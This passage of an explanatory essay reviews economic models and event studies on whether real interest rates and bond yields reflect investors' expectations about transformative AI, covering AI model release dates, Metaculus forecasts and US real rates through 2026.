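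With η = 1 and control of AI proportional to capital, the one-year real rate rises to 9.9% on timelines based on Cotra's forecasts and to 16.3% on those from the forecasting site Metaculus. Without the race, it would be about 3% in both cases. The 30-year rates rise to 12.2% and 12.5%, compared with 7.2% and 5.7% without the race. (These last two figures also help to answer an objection to the original argument, which leaves out investment. In Maresca's model people can invest more or less in response to the news, and long-term rates still go up.)

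Interest rates rise even though households save more, because only capital gives them a claim on future AI labour. Nobody will hold a bond unless it pays enough to make up for the claim they give up by not holding capital, even though the ordinary return on capital falls as more of it accumulates. Since all households save more, none of them gains an advantage over the others, and they all consume less in the meantime.

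The model is hard to take literally. Households begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The supply of AI labour is also fixed, so households compete for shares of a fixed total. Most importantly, bonds don't count towards a household's share. If they did, bonds and capital would have to pay the same return, and the extra saving would lower it. The sign of the effect therefore depends on whether a saver who owns government bonds could exchange them for a stake in AI in time.

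Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In both, workers expect to lose their wages to machines, so they try to save. Rates rise if workers can buy assets that will benefit from AI and those assets protect them better than bonds, and fall if they can buy only bonds. Many people own few or no shares, but most can buy some, so the real situation is presumably between these two cases.

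Saving by the rich might also hold rates down. As AI takes over paid tasks, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of what they receive. Their savings finance more data centres and machines, and the interest rate settles at a lower level once these are in place. People who already have more than they can spend may want wealth for status or power, or to leave to their children. They will then keep saving however little an extra dollar of consumption is worth to them, and ηg will greatly overstate the interest rate needed to make them save. If the rich saved only to consume later, as the Ramsey rule assumes, rates would not fall in this way, because fast growth would make them want to spend more now.

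## Would bond markets show these expectations?

Real rates can reveal what people expect from AI only if bond prices reflect those expectations. Chow and colleagues think they do, because anyone who spots a mispriced bond can profit from it. Traders who think a bond is too expensive will sell it until they no longer expect to gain. The resulting price is the best available guess, adjusted for risk. It will almost certainly be wrong, but nobody can predict whether it is too high or too low.

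Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give two examples of investors who seemed to know more than the public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, shareholders apparently identified the company responsible before any official finding. In 1954, after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, shares in producers of lithium, the bomb's secret ingredient, rose by 461%.

These cases are impressive but a poor match for this one. In both, the fact already existed, some people knew it, and they could expect to profit within months. Nobody has inside knowledge of the 2040s, and a bond trader who is right about them might wait many years to profit. Two successes are also weak evidence about how often markets fail, and the post lists tests of long-range market forecasts as future work.

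### A trillion dollars

Chow and colleagues also estimate how much money is at stake if long-term rates ought to be 3 percentage points higher, roughly the rise that Cotra's timelines imply. When interest rates rise by one point, a bond's price falls by a percentage about equal to its duration, which is roughly the average number of years until its payments arrive. Privately held US government bonds had an average duration of about 4 years, so a 3-point rise would cut the value of this $17 trillion market by about 12%, or $2 trillion. If only rates beyond ten years rise, the loss is a little over half as large, which Chow and colleagues round down to $1 trillion.

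That sum is the combined loss that all holders of long-term bonds would suffer. No trader could collect it, because that would mean betting against every one of those bonds at today's prices. But a single trader could still do well by betting against a fund of inflation-linked bonds. The same arithmetic gives a 60% loss for a fund with a duration of 20 years, though the true figure is closer to 45% because the duration rule exaggerates the effect of large rate rises. Chow and colleagues warn that the bet is risky, since rates might fall first and force the trader to give up before they rise.

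### What a low rate could mean

At the end of 2022, the model with Cotra's timelines and η = 1 gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. Investors may have thought Cotra's timelines were much too short, the model may be wrong, or the bonds may have been overpriced. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that we can call a price wrong only by the standard of some model, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of the model. This joint-hypothesis problem, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge, is worse than usual here because we don't know what investors believe either.

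η alone can account for much of the gap. With the same timelines, the model gives 7.7% at η = 2 and 4.3% at η = 0.5. Moving from one defensible value to the other closes more than half of a 6-point gap without any investor changing their mind about AI. Fear of a disaster that people survive could close the rest.

Chow and colleagues cite the historical link between real rates and growth as evidence that markets are efficient. If that link is real, it supports the model and market efficiency together, but only for the ordinary changes in growth in the data.

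### Do bond traders think about transformative AI?

When the post came out, a good objection to it was that bond prices might contain no forecast of transformative AI because bond traders had never considered it. ChatGPT was six weeks old, and Christensen and Rudebusch regard its launch as the first time that many investors had reason to think about the near-term economic effects of generative AI. Few people outside AI research had paid attention when Google unveiled LaMDA, the model behind its later chatbot, in 2021.

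The reply is that bond markets can reflect expectations about AI even if only a few traders think about it, as long as those traders have enough money. By 2026 there were plenty of them. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin cites Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion as an example of how much companies are borrowing to build data centres.

Halperin also discusses an essay by Citrini, which went viral in February 2026 and imagined AI replacing office workers until nobody could afford to buy what companies produced. Share prices reportedly fell in response. He takes this as a remarkable demonstration of how far ahead investors look, but he doubts the essay's economics, since the income from production has to go to someone. If so, investors were paying attention to AI but drawing the wrong conclusion, and their reaction doesn't support the claim that markets are efficient.

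### Winning when money no longer matters

Suppose a trader is convinced that transformative AI is ten years away and considers betting on rising interest rates. If the bet pays off only once AI arrives, the trader will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter, and so might reasonably decide not to make it.

The growth half of this objection depends on η. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that everyone, including them, will be about 14 times richer when the bet is settled in ten years (the result of 30% annual growth), and that otherwise they will be no richer than today. The second column of the table shows how much they would have to win for each dollar they risk. If they instead borrowed a dollar at a real rate of 2%, they would owe $1.22 after ten years. The third column shows the cost of repaying that $1.22 in the future where they are rich, measured by what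 a dollar is worth to them now.

| η | Winnings needed for each dollar risked | Cost of repaying a borrowed dollar if AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.70 | 33 cents |
| 1 | $14 | 9 cents |
| 2 | $190 | 0.6 cents |

A high η therefore makes betting less attractive and borrowing more attractive. Betting against a bond by selling a borrowed one would also amount to taking out a loan if the trader could spend the proceeds, but the broker normally keeps them as security. That leaves the trader with only a bet on the price, which helps only if the price moves while money is still worth having.

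Chow and colleagues answer that it probably would. Rates should rise as soon as other investors catch on, and the trader can take the profit then. To refuse the bet because of extinction risk, someone has to believe both that AI will go from harmless to lethal almost overnight and that investors will notice nothing beforehand. This seems right for someone who expects transformative AI in 20 years. It is less convincing for someone who expects it in three, who wins only if other investors are persuaded within about two. (It doesn't help to say that traders will buy early in anticipation, because each of them has the same problem of finding someone to sell to in time.)

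This weakens the post's strongest claim, that investors were rejecting forecasts of transformative AI within ten years. The shortest timelines imply the largest rise in rates, but they also leave traders the least time to correct a mispricing.

Believers can avoid the problem by borrowing or saving less, because they benefit immediately from an interest rate that is too low, even if it never corrects. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow to fund AI safety work for this reason.

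A few people who expect AI to make them rich can't move the market by spending more now. If 100,000 of them each spent an extra $100,000 a year, they would reduce world saving by $10 billion, out of tens of trillions. Most of them couldn't borrow at the government's rate, and banks don't accept expected wealth from AI as collateral. Tens of millions of ordinary savers would probably have to save less to raise real rates by several percentage points this way. Real rates would then be useful evidence of what the saving public expects, rather than what the best-informed investors expect.

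Bond prices probably respond to widely discussed possibilities that would play out over decades. A sudden transformation within a few years, which only a minority expects, is among the hardest possibilities for the market to price, so low rates are weak evidence against it.

### How bonds have responded to AI news

Andrews and Farboodi took a more direct approach, looking at what happened to yields when news about AI arrived. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

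Yields on US government bonds fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier near the time of 17 releases and later near the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group and did not change significantly around the second.

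Thirty events are not many, and plenty of other news moved bond yields in those three years. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used three tests to check whether the pattern could be chance:

- They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and checked how often these produced equally large changes.
- They kept the release dates fixed and slid the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, which allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other.
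- They ranked the releases by how much the Metaculus forecast moved and by how much yields moved, and checked whether the two rankings matched.

For the good-news releases, with 15 trading days on either side, the first test gives a p-value of 0.007 and the second 0.03, after correcting for the number of bonds examined. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this extreme if AI news had no effect. With 30 days on either side, the values rise to 0.04 and 0.12. The rankings match well over the shorter period but hardly at all over the longer one. This is fairly good evidence that yields fell around the releases, and weaker evidence that they stayed down.

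The pattern keeps the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three releases or control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. However, neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear response.

### What would investors have to believe?

On the simplest reading of the Chow–Halperin–Mazlish argument, yields moved the wrong way, since good news about AI progress should raise rates.

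To work out what the fall implies, Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the standard model and look at rates for lending that starts ten years from now. These fell by 0.098 points per release. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered rates more at longer horizons, and they found no sign of that. This leaves two terms:

change in δ + η × change in g = −0.098 points

Here g is expected yearly growth and δ is the yearly chance of either extinction or an end to scarcity. If growth expectations stayed the same, δ fell by 0.098 points. If δ stayed the same, g fell by 0.098/η points, which is 0.049 points at η = 2, the value Andrews and Farboodi assume, and 0.098 points at η = 1.

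Both readings are hard to believe. On the first, expected growth would have fallen over 30 releases by a total of about 1.5 percentage points at η = 2 and 2.9 points at η = 1. At η = 1, someone who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect the economy to shrink. On the second, δ could have fallen by 2.9 points only if investors had put the yearly chance of extinction or utopia at 2.9% or more before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Beliefs may have drifted back between releases, but Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

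Changes in δ can't fully explain the movements in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion, but ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities.

Fear of a disaster that people survive could more easily explain the fall in rates. At η = 2, a 1% chance each year of everyone's consumption permanently halving lowers real rates by 3 percentage points. A rise in that chance of 0.03 points per release, or about 1 point over all 30 releases, would be enough to explain the fall. Such a risk lowers rates equally at every horizon, so the test for uncertainty would miss it. Saving by workers who fear for their wages, or by the rich out of their gains from AI, could also explain the fall.

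Kung, Lustig and Paron have suggested that AI makes government debt safer. If AI raises growth, tax revenue rises too, and the US government is more likely to pay its debts in full. Investors would then accept lower yields on its bonds even if they were not trying to save more.

Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this. The price of five-year insurance against a US default mostly didn't move around the releases, although five-year yields fell. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened after good news, but it narrowed slightly. This second check is less reliable, because AI may have made some corporate borrowers safer too.

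### A second study with shorter windows

A window of 30 trading days on each side can include a lot of other news. Christensen and Rudebusch make this criticism and use three-day windows instead, arguing that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to react quickly. Their data run from January 2020 to September 2025, so they cover most of the same releases. After removing risk premiums, they get four estimates of the natural rate, each based on the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead.

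These estimates rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021. They fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases. The daily declines are statistically significant for three of the four estimates, but two of those are significant only at the 10% level. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of the overall rise, and real rates also fell around Federal Reserve meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

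The two studies share most of their events, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two, but the second shows that the fall doesn't depend on long windows. It also makes the safer-debt explanation less likely, since safer debt should mainly affect the premiums that Christensen and Rudebusch remove. They don't identify a cause. They mention precautionary saving and the view of Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair, that AI will hold inflation down, but find no support for either in saving rates or in surveys of expected inflation.

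If good news about AI lowers real rates, low rates don't show that investors are ignoring AI, which is a problem for the original argument. But a total fall of about 0.3 points is tiny compared with the rises that the model predicts for short timelines. This gives the argument some support, because investors seem to expect AI to matter for the economy but not to multiply growth tenfold soon.

### Real rates since 2023

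The 30-year US real rate has risen a good deal since the post. It averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). It was 2.96% on 4 August, according to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and late September 2026 came from real rates.

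The 30-year real interest rate rose by almost 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and August 2026, enough to cut the price of a bond with a 20-year duration by about 24%, before interest. Anyone who followed the post's advice to bet against long-term bonds is therefore ahead. In the post's model, the rate would rise by the same amount if investors went from ruling out transformative AI to giving it somewhat more than a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years.

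Without further evidence, the rise in real rates can't be attributed to AI expectations, since rates fell around the AI releases themselves. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin puts the increase since the depths of the pandemic at 3 to 4 percentage points and says it is probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thinks real rates rule out only the most extreme scenario over a short horizon. He finds a surge in growth like that of the late 1990s, with very profitable AI companies, entirely plausible, and considers much faster growth possible in the longer run.

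### Has AI progress proved the bond market wrong?

AI has become far more capable since January 2023, but that does not by itself show that investors were wrong to keep rates low. On Metaculus, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95% since autumn 2023, as Andrews and Farboodi note. Someone who had bet at the end of 2022 on AI becoming more capable would have done very well.

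Bondholders, by contrast, care about how rich people will be when the bond pays out and whether anyone will be alive to collect. Neither has changed much so far. In March 2026 Halperin put current US growth at 2% to 3%, about where it was before ChatGPT. Faster progress in AI is a good reason to expect higher growth or greater danger later, but how much depends on how quickly companies can put AI to use, who gets the income, and whether people keep control of AI. An investor could therefore have predicted every model release correctly and still have been content to lend at 1.6%.

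Ordinary growth so far doesn't prove the investors right either. Even a forecaster who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 thought it equally likely to arrive later or never, and most of the probability in Cotra's timelines falls in the 2030s or later. A 30-year bond issued at the end of 2022 covers much of that later period, since it matures in 2052.
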